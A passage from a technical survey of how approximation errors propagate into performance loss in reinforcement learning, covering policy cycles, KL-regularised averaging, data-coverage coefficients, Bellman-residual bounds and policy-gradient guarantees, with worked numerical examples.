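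| What the system runs | Limit on the loss | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest policy only | 2γε/(1−γ)² | 180ε | 19,800ε |
| Cycle as long as the effective horizon | 2γε/((1−γ)(1−γ^m)) | 27.6ε | 312ε |
| Cycle of all past policies | 2γε/(1−γ) | 18ε | 198ε |

Cycling through several policies takes more memory than following one. A cycle as long as the effective horizon requires storing 10 policies at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99, which is a lot if each policy is a large neural network. The system also has to keep track of its place in the cycle, since its action no longer depends on the current state alone. A cycle can be useful even though a single fixed policy is optimal in every state, because finding that policy requires exact values.

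Value iteration needs no other change, because it already produces the policies. Policy iteration has to estimate the value of the cycle in every round, instead of that of the newest policy. If the cycle includes every policy since the start, the bound also contains a term 2(k−1)γ^k V_max, which at γ = 0.9 exceeds V_max from rounds 2 to 41. Even without errors, such a cycle may not improve from one round to the next. Scherrer and Lesner therefore also analyse a version with a fixed cycle length, which avoids the extra term.

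Lesner and Scherrer later proved that the bound is tight for every cycle length. They change the chain so that the wrong action jumps m−1 states up. The other policies in the cycle then move the system back down to the state where the newest policy takes the wrong action again. With m = 2 and γ = 0.9, the loss is 18ε every two steps, for a discounted total of about 95ε.

### Averaging the errors

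Another remedy is to stop the policy from changing too much in a single round. A common measure of the change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if two probability distributions are equal and grows as they move apart. KL regularisation picks action probabilities that maximise the estimated Q-value minus λ times the divergence from the previous policy, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The solution multiplies each action's old probability by exp(Q̂_k(s,a)/λ) and rescales the results to sum to 1. If the first policy chooses all actions equally often, then after k rounds

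π_k(a|s) is proportional to exp((Q̂₀(s,a) + … + Q̂_{k−1}(s,a))/λ)

The policy thus depends on the sum of all past estimates, so an error in one round can cancel an error of the opposite sign in another. Vieillard and colleagues (2020), in *Leverage the Average*, turn this into a bound for value iteration with the KL penalty in both the policy and the value update:

loss ≤ (2/(1−γ)) × max over s, a of |(ε₁ + … + ε_k)/k| + a term that shrinks like 1/k

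Here ε_j is the error that round j adds to the estimate of Q for a given state and action. The bound follows from adding up the k updates. The average of the estimates then satisfies the Bellman equation except for the average error and a remainder of order 1/k. If a Bellman update changes a function by at most δ, the function lies within δ/(1−γ) of both the optimal values and the values of its greedy policy. The policy therefore loses at most 2δ/(1−γ).

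How much this helps depends on the kind of error. If the noise is independent between rounds and has a standard deviation of 0.1, its average over 100 rounds has a standard deviation of 0.01. In the chain, state i receives an error of +ε in round i−1 and −ε in round i, which cancel. If the same errors affected both actions of each state under KL regularisation, the average error after k rounds would be at most ε/k and the bound would tend to zero. Errors do not cancel if the same bias recurs in every round, for example because the fitted function cannot represent a sharp drop in value near a hazard. Even then, the bound tends to 2ε/(1−γ), which has only one factor of the horizon, 1/(1−γ).

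In exchange, early errors fade more slowly. The remainder is of order V_max/((1−γ)k), so at γ = 0.99 the bound can fall below V_max only after hundreds of rounds. The result also assumes that the policy update is exact and that all errors are in the Q-values.

### Finite horizons

In a problem with a fixed number of stages T and no discounting, errors add. Dynamic programming starts at the last stage and works backwards, producing a separate value function and policy for each stage. If each stage adds an error of at most ε, the values at the start are off by at most Tε, and the resulting policies lose at most 2Tε. This bound grows with T rather than T² because each policy acts only once.

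Lesner and Scherrer explain why cycling through stored policies helps by cutting off a discounted problem after T steps and solving it backwards. The loss is at most 2(1−γ^T)ε/(1−γ) plus the value of the rewards after the cut. With γ = 0.9, ε = 0.01 and T = 50, this bound is about 0.25, compared with 1.8 for the newest policy from ordinary value iteration, but it requires storing 50 policies.

Della Vecchia and Filipović (2026), in *Error Propagation in Dynamic Programming*, split the error at each stage into three parts. One comes from fitting a function to a finite sample, another from simulating a limited number of next states, and the third from the stage after it. Their recursion for the mean squared value error is, up to constants,

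E_t ≤ (1/n_t)^{β/(β+1)} + c × E_{t+1}

where n_t is the number of sampled states and β, at most 1, measures how smooth the target function is. With β = 1, four times as many samples halve the newly added squared error. The factor c decides whether old errors fade or grow on their way back to the start. For an American option, which its holder can exercise at any time up to expiry, c is e^{−2r} for an interest rate r per stage. At 5%, each stage passes on about 90% of the squared error.

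Tests of the method cover options on baskets of 2 to 40 assets. For one type of option with a known benchmark price, every estimate is within 0.01 of the benchmark. The theorem and these tests concern only the option's value. They do not bound how much the holder loses by exercising at the wrong time, which would require a further step from values to decisions.

### Errors along the policy's own path

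*Occupation-Weighted Performance Bounds for Rollout Policies in Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (Hansson and Wahlberg, 2026) studies greedy policies for tasks with neither a discount factor nor a fixed number of stages, such as driving a robot to a goal at the lowest expected cost. It starts from the identity that, if the policy is certain to reach the goal at finite expected cost, its excess cost equals the expected sum of the action gaps along its path. A mistake in a state therefore counts only when the policy visits that state, and it counts again on every visit.

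The same identity holds with discounting, where it reads

V*(s₀) − V^π(s₀) = (1/(1−γ)) × Σ d^π(s) × [V*(s) − Q*(s,π(s))]

with d^π the occupancy when the policy starts in s₀. In the chain, a policy that starts in the bad state and stays there has an occupancy of 1 in that state and an action gap of nearly 18ε, which gives the loss of nearly 180ε. If it starts ten states higher, the occupancy of the bad state is only 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, and the loss is smaller in proportion.

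A greedy action has a gap of at most twice the value error at the possible next states, so Hansson and Wahlberg can give each visited state its own error bound. If only a uniform error bound ε is known, the excess cost is at most 2ε times the expected number of steps to the goal. They construct a chain that comes arbitrarily close to this factor of 2. The factor drops to 1 if the estimate is never too low, or never too high, because the worst case needs errors of opposite sign.

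The number of steps depends on the policy, and a bad policy may never reach the goal. When every step costs 1, Hansson and Wahlberg prove that an error ε below one half guarantees arrival, with an expected time of at most 1/(1−2ε) times the optimum. If the optimum is 20 steps and ε is 0.02, the policy needs at most 20.83 steps on average. The guarantee fails when the error is exactly one half. In their example, one state is two steps from the goal and the next is one step away, but the estimate is 1.5 for both. Staying and moving on then have the same estimated cost, so the policy may stay forever.

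Simulation can show how often a policy visits each state, but Hansson and Wahlberg point out that it cannot certify the error relative to V*. Bounding that error requires another source, such as a smaller problem with an exact solution or proven upper and lower bounds on V*.

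## Average errors and how well the training data cover the states

The worst-case constants of the previous section apply only if an error limit holds in every state, and ordinary learning methods don't provide one. They fit a value function to sampled states by minimising the average error, usually squared, under the distribution ν that produces the samples. For this reason, Scherrer (2018), in *On the Performance Bounds of some Policy Search Dynamic Programming Algorithms*, considers bounds based on the largest error to have limited applicability in practice.

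A bound on the average error also bounds the worst-case error, but much more loosely. If N states have equal weight, a single state may account for all the error, and its error is then N times the average and √N times the root-mean-square error. These factors are 1,000,000 and 1,000 for a million states, and 10⁸⁰ and 10⁴⁰ for the 10⁸⁰ strings of twenty words mentioned earlier.

Suppose γ = 0.99, the average error is 0.001 and one state has a training weight of one in a million. The error in that state could be as large as 0.001/0.000001 = 1,000. Since V_max is only 100, the average does not restrict the estimate there.

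### Which states cause the loss

Whether a large error in one state matters depends on how often the policy's decisions involve that state. The proof of the classical bound replaces every error with the largest one, so the bound doesn't reflect this. Keeping the errors separate gives a tighter bound.

Let e(s) be the absolute difference between V̂(s) and V*(s), and let π be greedy for V̂. In any state, the action gap of the greedy action is at most γ times the sum of two averages of e, one over the states that can follow the optimal action and one over those that can follow the greedy action. The total loss is the sum of these gaps, weighted by occupancy and divided by 1−γ, so

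μ(V* − V^π) ≤ (2γ/(1−γ)) × Σ w(s) e(s)

Here w is the probability distribution of the final state of a process that starts in μ and follows π, with probability 1−γ of stopping before each step. After it stops following π, the process takes one more step, using π's action or the optimal action with equal probability. If e(s) is ε everywhere, the formula reduces to the classical bound.

Rémi Munos proved the corresponding theorem for approximate policy iteration in 2003. After many rounds, the loss is at most 2γ/(1−γ)² times a weighted average, over states, of the error in each round. Each state's weight is the probability that a random path ends there. The path starts in a state drawn from μ, follows the optimal policy for a random number of steps and then the newest policy for another random number, and takes its last step under the newest, the previous or the optimal policy. Errors in states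 that no such path reaches do not affect the bound.

The bottling machine shows how much this can matter. Suppose V̂ gives 10 for both the working state and the jam, when the true values are 10 and 9. Clearing and waiting then tie, so the policy may wait forever. If the machine starts jammed, w puts half the weight on the jam, where waiting leads, and half on the working state, where clearing leads. The weighted error is 0.5 and the bound is 18 × 0.5 = 9, which is exactly the loss. If the machine starts in working order, both policies keep it there, so the weighted error and the loss are both zero. The average error on the training data is the same in both cases, and is 0.01 if 1% of the data come from the jam.

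Nobody can compute w before training, because it depends on the optimal policy and on policies that the algorithm has yet to produce. Munos therefore added a condition called uniform stochasticity, which requires a constant C such that

P(s′|s,a) ≤ C × ν(s′) for all s, a and s′.

Every route in the definition of w ends with a transition, so w(s) is at most Cν(s) wherever the system starts. A small average error therefore guarantees near-optimality in every state, with C as an extra factor in the bound.

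The condition suits systems with a lot of randomness. Santos, Carvalho and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Data Distribution on Q-learning with Function Approximation*, note that noisier dynamics make C smaller. If ν is uniform and each action scatters the system evenly over a tenth of the states, C is 10. But if some action leads to a particular state with certainty, C is at least 1 divided by that state's training weight. For the bottling machine with 1% of the data from the jam, C is 100. In a deterministic system where each of the N states can result from some action, C is at least N, so the condition doesn't improve on the crude conversion from average to worst case.

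### The coverage coefficient

A less demanding approach compares the training data with the states that policies reach from μ, instead of with every single transition. Chen and Jiang (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, call a distribution over state–action pairs admissible if some policy produces it after some number of steps. The policy may be random and may change over time. Their coverage coefficient is the smallest C for which

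p(s,a) ≤ C × ν(s,a) for every admissible p and every s and a.

Bounds for repeated approximate updates then take the form

average loss ≤ (2γ/(1−γ)²) × C × average error.

For the root-mean-square error, √C replaces C.

The state with a training weight of one in a million illustrates what C measures. For a single estimate at γ = 0.99, the factor 2γ/(1−γ) is 198. If the relevant policies also reach the state one time in a million, and the data match them elsewhere, then C is 1 and the average loss is at most 198 × 0.001, or about 0.2. If they reach it one time in a thousand, C is 1,000 and the bound is 198, which is uninformative because values lie between 0 and 100 and the loss cannot exceed 100 anyway. Restricting the estimates to that range would reduce the bound to about 20, a hundred times the 0.2 obtained when the data match.

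The largest ratio can overstate a mismatch that affects only one rare state. Farahmand, Munos and Szepesvári (2010), whose definition Santos and colleagues reproduce, instead use the root-mean-square ratio under ν. In the example with a visit rate of one in a thousand, this lowers the coefficient from 1,000 to about 1.4. The new coefficient multiplies the root-mean-square error, so if that error is 0.001, the bound is 0.28, compared with 6.3 using the largest ratio.

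This improvement depends on the system seldom being in the rare state. If the system starts there and half of w falls on that state, as in the jam, the root-mean-square ratio is 500 and the bound is 99 out of a possible 100.

A practitioner can't use either version to decide what data to collect, because both depend on every state that any policy might reach. Santos and colleagues tested two offline Q-learning algorithms, which learn from a fixed dataset, in several environments. Widely spread data generally worked well, and the algorithms benefited from data that were somewhat diverse and somewhat close to what the optimal policy would produce.

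### Methods that need less coverage

Learning a good policy often doesn't require data that cover every possible policy. *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (2020) gives the example of a choice between a good action and a bad one, where the data contain mostly the good one. If the good action makes up 999 of every 1,000 samples, finding the good policy should be easy, but C is 1,000 because one possible policy always picks the bad action.

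Conservative policy iteration, which Sham Kakade and John Langford introduced in 2002, needs the starting distribution ν to cover only the states that the optimal policy visits. Each round collects states by running the current policy π from starts drawn from ν, then looks for a policy π′ that improves on π on average over those states. The new policy follows π′ with a small probability α at each step and π otherwise. The gain from following π′ is proportional to α. The harm comes from deviating again after an earlier deviation has changed which states the system visits, so it is proportional to α², and the gain is larger when α is small enough.

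The algorithm stops when the remaining improvement is small. To see what this guarantees, apply the loss identity of the previous section with the two policies exchanged:

V*(s₀) − V^π(s₀) = (1/(1−γ)) × Σ d^{π*}(s) × [Q^π(s,π*(s)) − V^π(s)]

The bracket is the gain from taking one optimal action and then returning to π. This is at most the gain from the best single action before returning to π, which is never negative. When the algorithm stops, the average of this best-action gain over the states that π visits is at most ε + ρ, where ρ is the stopping tolerance and ε is the average one-step value that the search for π′ may miss.

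The identity needs an average over the states that the optimal policy visits, so two conversions remain. Since π starts in ν, its occupancy of each state is at least (1−γ)ν(s), which costs a factor of 1/(1−γ). If the optimal policy's occupancy is at most C₁ν(s) everywhere, the second conversion costs a factor of C₁. Together they give

average loss ≤ C₁(ε + ρ)/(1−γ)²

Policy search by dynamic programming is a different method with a similar guarantee. Bagnell and colleagues proposed it in 2003 for problems with a fixed number of stages, and Scherrer (2014), in *Approximate Policy Iteration Schemes*, adapted it to discounted problems. It builds a plan backwards, with the newest policy acting first, as in the cycles of past policies described earlier. Each round adds a decision at the front and leaves the rest of the plan unchanged, so the loss after k rounds is at most the new error plus γ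 times the average of the previous loss over the states to which the optimal action leads. Errors therefore carry over from round to round only through the optimal policy's state transitions.

#### How the coefficients compare

Scherrer's comparison uses four main coefficients, numbered here from best to worst. When the optimal policy is followed for i steps from μ, c*(i) is the largest ratio of the resulting state distribution to ν. The coefficient c(i) is the largest such ratio for any sequence of policies.

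| Coefficient | What the training data have to cover | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| C₁ | the optimal policy's overall occupancy | largest d^{π*}(s)/ν(s) |
| C₂ | the optimal policy's states at each step | (1−γ) Σ γ^i c*(i) |
| C₃ | every policy's states at each step | (1−γ) Σ γ^i c(i) |
| C₄ | the same, with more weight on later steps | (1−γ)² Σ (i+1) γ^i c(i) |

If one of these is finite, those above it are too, but those below it may be infinite. Suppose the optimal policy walks down a corridor of 100 states and stays at the end. If ν equals the policy's occupancy, C₁ is 1 but C₂ is 100, because the policy is in a single state at each step, and that state has only a small probability under ν. In an endless corridor, with ν chosen the same way, C₂ would be infinite.

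The gap between C₂ and C₃ comes from policies nobody would want to use. Suppose 1,000 actions in the starting state each lead to a different state. Any ν gives at least one of those states a weight of 0.001 or less, so c(1) is at least 1,000. The optimal policy enters only one of those states, and C₁ is 1 if the data match that policy's occupancy. With infinitely many actions, as in Scherrer's example, no ν makes C₃ or C₄ finite.

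Some choice of ν always makes C₂ finite, contrary to Scherrer's statement that C₂, unlike C₁, may be infinite for every ν. Let ν be a mixture that gives the optimal policy's distribution after i steps a weight of (1−√γ)γ^{i/2}. Then c*(i) is at most the inverse of that weight, and summing the series gives C₂ ≤ (1+√γ)/(1−√γ) for every problem. This bound is about 38 at γ = 0.9.

#### What each method guarantees

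The next table gives the guarantees up to constant factors. ε is the one-step value lost to imperfect greedy choices in each round, averaged over the method's training distribution.

| Method | Average loss | Number of rounds | Policies stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate policy iteration | C₄ε/(1−γ)², or C₃ε log(1/ε)/(1−γ)² | log(1/ε)/(1−γ) | 1 |
| Conservative policy iteration | C₁ε/(1−γ)² | 1/ε² | one per round |
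| Policy search by dynamic programming | C₁ε log(1/ε)/(1−γ)², or C₂ε/(1−γ) | log(1/ε)/(1−γ) | one per round |

With γ = 0.9, V_max = 10 and ε = 0.01, the full formulas give 70 rounds for approximate policy iteration and 77 for policy search by dynamic programming. Conservative policy iteration may need up to 65 million rounds, but its bound is 2 if C₁ is 1, while the corresponding bound for policy search is about 7.7. Training policy search on the mixture described above, for which C₂ is at most 38, lowers its bound to about 3.8.

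Cycling through the last m policies lies between these methods. The bound then weights the coverage of policies other than the optimal one by roughly γ^m, which is about 4% for γ = 0.9 and m = 30.

Scherrer tested the methods on about 800 randomly generated problems with 50 to 200 states. The original form of conservative policy iteration was left out because it was too slow, having taken several million rounds on one problem with 100 states. A variant that searches for a larger step usually converged in fewer than ten rounds. Ordinary approximate policy iteration had the worst average loss and the most variable results, while policy search by dynamic programming did best overall. The differences nearly vanished when each action could lead to many states, as expected from the coefficients, which all stay finite under strong randomness.

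The comparison assumes that every method achieves the same ε, although their training problems may differ in difficulty. Conservative policy iteration also needs a simulator or a system that it can restart from ν. Generating each training state takes 1/(1−γ) steps on average, or 100 steps when γ = 0.99.

We also learn little from a small C₁ about states that the optimal policy avoids. If the bottling machine always starts in working order and all training data come from the working state, C₁ is 1, and run-and-wait satisfies the guarantee perfectly despite its loss when starting from the jammed state.

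### Training on the policy's own states

In conservative policy iteration, the training states change with the policy. *Performance Loss Bounds for Approximate Value Iteration with State Aggregation* (Van Roy, 2006) shows how much changing them can help in state aggregation. Let e be the smallest worst-case error that any assignment of values to the groups can achieve. With fixed training weights, value iteration converges to an assignment whose greedy policy loses at most 4γe/(1−γ)² in the worst state. With equal weights, no smaller bound of this kind is possible.

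If the weights match the long-run share of time that the resulting policy spends in each state, the average loss under those weights is at most 2γe/(1−γ). At γ = 0.99, this bound is 198e instead of 39,600e.

A simplified version of Van Roy's example shows where the difference comes from. It has two hubs, A and B, and many outlying states. A always leads back to itself with a reward of 0. From B, the controller can move to A for a reward of 0 or stay for a penalty of κ per step. Half of the outlying states give a reward of −2 and lead to A, and the other half give +2 and lead to B. The optimal values are 0 at both hubs, −2 in A's outlying states and +2 in B's. The learner groups each hub with its outlying states, so its best approximation assigns −1 to A's group and +1 to B's, which gives e = 1.

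With equal weights, the outlying states dominate the fit. The learner assigns A the same value as its group, so at γ = 0.9 the group's value satisfies v = −2 + 0.9v, which gives −20. The value of B's group is +20 for the same reason. At B, moving has an estimated value of −18 and staying has one of 18 − κ, so the policy stays for any penalty κ below 36. Its loss can therefore approach the bound of 360.

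The policy's own distribution puts nearly all the weight on the hubs, because the system rarely passes through an outlying state. Both groups then get values close to 0, so the policy moves to A and avoids the penalty. The estimates for the outlying states are off by 2, more than the best possible error of 1, but these errors don't affect the decision at B.

Van Roy's earlier bound covers the worst state, while the new one covers an average over the states the policy visits. He justifies comparing them when γ is close to 1 and every state can reach every other, because the starting state then makes almost no difference after multiplying by 1−γ. At a fixed γ, the new bound does not guarantee near-optimality in every state. A dangerous state that the policy rarely visits has almost no weight in either the training or the result.

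Another difficulty is that the weights and the policy depend on each other, so a consistent solution may not exist. Including some random exploration ensures that one does and adds a small term to the bound, but Van Roy knew of no algorithm that was certain to find it. Temporal-difference learning is a common method that updates the value of each state it visits towards the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. If a suitable version of it converges, its limit is such a solution.

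### Whether coverage is necessary and sufficient

The bounds so far take the size of the error as given. A learner with a fixed dataset also needs enough samples to make that error small. Chen and Jiang prove that fitted Q-iteration, which repeatedly fits a function to one-step updates of the previous one, has an average loss of at most ηV_max with high probability if the number of samples is of the order of

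C × ln(number of candidate functions)/(η²(1−γ)⁴)

The required number grows in proportion to C, and raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by 10,000. The result also assumes completeness, meaning that the Bellman update of each candidate function is itself a candidate. This is stronger than realizability, which requires only that Q* be a candidate. Adding a function to the set can break completeness but never realizability.

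Some limit on C is necessary. The proof would be trivial if data were missing, so Chen and Jiang let the learner choose the best possible data distribution. They consider a tree in which each action leads to a new branch and only the leaves give rewards. Each leaf gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2, except for one leaf where the probability is slightly higher. With two actions and γ = 0.95, the tree is 20 levels deep and has about a million leaves. Any data distribution gives some leaf a weight of at most one in a million, so C is at least a million. The learner has to test the leaves more or less one by one, even though completeness and realizability both hold.

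Poor coverage can thus come from the environment as well as the data. But a large environment does not always have a large C. Chen and Jiang give the example of a grid world that shows the learner random images of its current cell. Even if the number of images is practically unlimited, some data distribution achieves a C equal to the number of cells times the number of actions, which is 400 for 100 cells and four actions.

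They also conjectured that coverage and realizability are not sufficient without completeness. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, proved this with a problem that has only one real decision. In the starting state, one action leads to a known, steady reward, and the other leads to a random member of a hidden group of intermediate states. The learner has to work out whether that group is worth more than the known reward.

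Each member of the hidden group leads to a good final state with probability α and otherwise to a worthless one. No policy can reach the remaining intermediate states, but they are in the data anyway, and they lead to a third final state with probability β and otherwise to the worthless one. The problem comes in two versions:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of intermediate states in the hidden group | 1/2 | 1/4 |
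| α | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| β | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Data that end in the good state | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Data that end in the third state | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| Data that end in the worthless state | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Better first action | the known reward | the hidden group |

The overall frequencies are the same in both versions, so the learner can tell them apart only by seeing the same intermediate state more than once. Two visits to the same state both end in the worthless state 31% of the time in version 1 and 25% in version 2. Such repeats are rare when there are many states. The reward of the third final state would also identify the version, but the data never include it, because no policy can reach that state and coverage does not require it.

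Foster and colleagues prove that any algorithm needs at least on the order of S^{1/3} samples, where S is the number of states, to avoid losing a fixed share of V_max in one of the versions. This bound holds even though C is at most 16 and there are only two candidate value functions, one of which is exactly right for every policy. If the data contained only reachable states, estimating α would be easy. The coverage coefficient penalises missing data but not irrelevant data, a problem the paper calls over-coverage.

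A second theorem shows that the difficulty remains even when all the data are collected with real policies, because such data can still over-represent states that matter little for the decision. The number of samples the learner needs then grows either as a power of S, apart from logarithmic factors, or exponentially in C or the effective horizon.

These results leave several combinations of assumptions, with different answers:

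| Coverage | Value functions | Can the learner avoid a sample size that grows with S? |
|---|---|---|
| No limit on C | complete and realizable | no, according to Chen and Jiang |
| Small C over all policies | complete | yes, according to Chen and Jiang |
| Small C over all policies | realizable only | no, according to Foster and colleagues |
| Uniform stochasticity with a small constant | realizable only | yes, according to Xie and Jiang (2021) |

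The positive result in the last row, which Foster and colleagues report, relies on the same kind of condition as Munos's 2003 theorem. If transitions are deterministic, realizability and a small C over all policies are sufficient, so the two-version problem depends on its random transitions.

The negative results apply to every algorithm, so a later method can succeed only by assuming more about the data, the value functions or the environment. Even then, the guarantee may cover only the average gap, as it does for fixed logs in Chi, Chen and Wei's 2025 survey.

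## Whether the bounds can be computed for a trained neural network

Applying the classical bound to a particular network requires measuring ε, the network's distance from V*. Singh and Yee report that Ronald Williams and Leemon Baird objected in 1993 that nobody can compute ε in practice because V* is unknown. The usual substitute is the Bellman residual, TV̂ − V̂, the difference between the estimate V̂ and its one-step update. Computing it requires the rewards, the transition probabilities and V̂, but not V*.

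### A bound without V*

Let δ be the largest absolute residual over all states, and E the largest difference between V̂ and V*. Then V̂ differs from TV̂ by at most δ. Because the update T is a contraction that leaves V* unchanged, TV̂ differs from V* by at most γE. So E ≤ δ + γE, which gives E ≤ δ/(1−γ).

Singh and Yee put this value of E into their own theorem and get 2γδ/(1−γ)². For tighter bounds they refer to Williams and Baird, who also published *Tight Performance Bounds on Greedy Policies Based on Imperfect Value Functions* (1994). One of the two horizon factors is in fact unnecessary. Let π be greedy for V̂. An update that uses π's action instead of the best one gives the same result at V̂, since π's action is the best one there. V̂ is therefore within δ/(1−γ) of V^π too, by the same argument. One more update shrinks both distances by γ, so TV̂ is within γδ/(1−γ) of V* and of V^π,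 and

V*(s) − V^π(s) ≤ 2γδ/(1−γ) for every state s.

This is the classical bound with the measurable quantity δ in place of ε. Since δ is never more than (1+γ)ε, the substitution at most doubles the bound, and it can make the bound much smaller. In the earlier example, where V̂ exceeds V* by 50 in every state and γ = 0.99, the residual is only 0.5 in size and the bound falls from 9,900 to 99.

Adding a constant to V̂ shifts all residuals by the same amount, so only their spread matters, as with value errors. If TV̂ − V̂ lies between m and M in every state, the loss is at most γ(M−m)/(1−γ). For the bottling machine with an initial guess of 0, the residuals are 1 and 0, and this bound is 9, which is exactly the loss from waiting in the jam. After one update, both residuals are 0.9, so the bound is zero and the greedy policy must be optimal. This can be shown without knowing V*.

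### Small residuals with large value errors

*Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a small residual, averaged over a dataset, indicates that a neural network's values are accurate. Its networks estimated Q^π for a fixed target policy, so the residual uses that policy's next action instead of the best one.

The target policies were fully trained controllers for five simulated robots. The data came from these policies or noisier versions of them. At noise level 0.5, the data-collecting policy chose a random action half the time and also added noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. One method minimised the squared residual directly. Another, fitted Q-evaluation, repeatedly fitted the network to one-step targets computed from an older copy of itself. The simulator is deterministic, so each recorded transition gives the exact residual.

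The table shows the results at noise level 0.5, with the value error as a share of the average true value.

| Robot | Direct minimisation: squared residual | Value error | Fitted Q-evaluation: squared residual | Value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.09 | 50% | 144 | 25% |
| Hopper | 0.23 | 63% | 170 | 22% |
| Walker2d | 0.26 | 43% | 35 | 21% |
| Ant | 0.35 | 56% | 343 | 30% |
| Humanoid | 0.07 | 63% | 484 | 10% |

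On Humanoid, direct minimisation reached a squared residual almost 7,000 times smaller, but with six times the value error. It did much better on data from the target policy, where its value error was at most 16%. On such data, smaller residuals also went with smaller value errors within one algorithm, but did not reliably do so between algorithms.

The residual can be small when the value error is large, partly because errors at successive steps can cancel. The residual equals the value error at one step minus γ times the average error at the next. If every value is too high by 1 and γ = 0.99, the residual is 0.01. If the errors are +1 or −1 at random, the absolute residual averages about 1. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that, for the same γ, an average absolute residual of 1 on the target policy's own states is compatible with an average absolute value error anywhere from about 0.5 to 100.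 This matters less for choosing actions than it might seem, because an error common to all states doesn't change which action ranks highest.

Missing data are a more serious problem. Suppose that all rewards are 0 and the dataset holds a single transition, from s to s′. With γ = 0.99, estimates of 99 for s and 100 for s′ give a residual of zero, although both true values are 0. Minimising the residual directly can produce such errors, because it adjusts both estimates at once. If the bottling machine never jammed while the data were collected, an estimate can be correct in the working state and have a residual of zero on every recorded transition, yet assign 10 to waiting in the jam and 9 to clearing it, so that its greedy policy waits in the jam forever.

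Theory had seemed to favour residual minimisation. Scherrer (2010), in *Should one compute the Temporal Difference fix point or minimize the Bellman Residual?*, notes that residual minimisation has a performance guarantee for linear approximations of a policy's value, while temporal-difference learning in general has none. He also gives examples in which each method does better than the other. Lee and Yang (2026), in *Bellman Residual Minimization for Control*, write that few researchers have studied residual minimisation for finding a policy rather than evaluating one. They describe it as often less efficient than dynamic programming but more stable with function approximation.

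### Ranking networks by their residuals

Zitovsky, de Marchi and colleagues (2023) argue in *Revisiting Bellman Errors for Offline Model Selection* that earlier researchers gave up on the Bellman residual partly because they measured it badly. In a random environment, a recorded transition shows only one of the possible next states, so the squared difference between a candidate's value and the one-step target includes noise. If the next state is worth 0 or 10 with equal probability and γ = 0.9, even Q* has an average squared difference of 20.25. For each candidate, they therefore train a second network to predict the average one-step target from the state and action, then compare the candidate with this prediction on held-out data.

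The test used four Atari games, with three datasets per game and usually 100 candidate networks per dataset. A method scored 0% if it picked the five worst policies and 100% if it picked the five best. The corrected residual scored 95% on Pong (against 87% for the uncorrected one), 81% on Breakout (64%), 69% on Asterix (60%) and 65% on Seaquest (47%). The computation took almost a week per dataset on six A100 GPUs.

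Residuals can help to choose between networks if at least one candidate has a small residual. In a four-state test problem, among the candidates with large residuals, the one with the smallest residual had a return of only 0.185, while the highest return was 0.953.

A good ranking is still far from a guarantee. Zitovsky and colleagues prove that the average loss is at most 2/(ψ(1−γ)²) times the root-mean-square residual if every state–action pair makes up at least a fraction ψ of the data. With a million equally common pairs and γ = 0.99, that factor is 20 billion. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the loss can't exceed 100 anyway, so the bound is informative only when the residual is below 0.000000005.

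### What a training run does not supply

Bounding the loss in every state requires the largest residual over all states. Suppose a million independently sampled states all have residuals below some limit. Then, with 95% confidence, states with residuals above the limit have a total probability of at most about three in a million under the sampling distribution. The sample gives no upper bound on the residuals in those states.

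Samples can bound the residual's maximum if the residual cannot change too fast between them. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) give the condition in *Monotone Neural Policy Iteration for High-Dimensional First-Order Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Equations*: if the residual changes by at most Λ per unit of distance, its maximum is at most the largest sampled value plus Λ times the greatest distance from any state to the nearest sample. Using this bound requires establishing Λ as well as taking enough samples. With Λ = 1 and states in a unit cube, a regular grid that keeps the added term to at most 0.1 needs 64 points in two dimensions and about 1.1 trillion in ten.

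One of their tests shows that samples can miss a defect completely. A controller moves along a line at a speed of at most 1 and tries to minimise its final distance from the origin. With time τ left, the optimal value at position x is |x| − τ, or 0 if that is negative. Without the cut-off, |x| − τ also satisfies the continuous-time Bellman equation everywhere except at x = 0. Every network trained on the ordinary residual converged to this wrong function, with a training loss of 3 × 10⁻⁸ and a value error of 0.5. A residual computed from neighbouring points spreads the defect over a narrow band, and concentrating samples there reduced the error to between 0.07 and 0.10.

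Bounds on the average loss need the coverage coefficient instead, which can't be computed from a training log either. *Approximate Dynamic Programming with Basis Function Learning* (2026) derives a bound with a separate term for the weight that a policy puts on states outside the set its algorithm controls. This term is generally the largest, and running the algorithm for longer doesn't reduce it. The paper calls its bound "diagnostic rather than tight".

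Finally, the update T is defined for one fixed environment. Suppose a network has zero residual in training, with γ = 0.99 and values between 0 and 100. If the environment then changes so that 1% of each action's transition probability moves to different next states, the residual can rise to 0.99. At that residual, the bound on the loss is 196, nearly twice V_max.

### Policy-gradient methods

Policy-gradient methods, which are commonly used for reinforcement learning on language models, adjust a policy's parameters directly, in the direction that increases its estimated return. The resulting policy need not be greedy for any value function, so neither ε nor δ bounds its loss. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) bases its bounds on how much improvement the gradient indicates is still possible.

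Take a policy stored as a table of action probabilities and trained from starting states drawn from μ. Let G be the largest increase in average return that the gradient predicts for a switch to any other policy. For any distribution ρ of starting states in use,

average loss under ρ ≤ D × G/(1−γ)

where D, the distribution mismatch coefficient, is the largest ratio between the optimal policy's occupancy when it starts from ρ and the training distribution μ. It is the same ratio as C₁ in the guarantee for conservative policy iteration. If the bottling machine always starts in working order during training, run-and-wait has G = 0 and training stops. For a start in the jam D is infinite, so the theorem gives no limit on the loss there.

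If half of the training starts are in the jam, D is 1.8. Even then, for a machine with two states, the theorem for plain gradient ascent guarantees a loss below 0.1 only after about 75 billion steps. With exact gradients, natural policy gradient, a variant that rescales each step, needs at most 2,000 steps, and its bound doesn't contain D.

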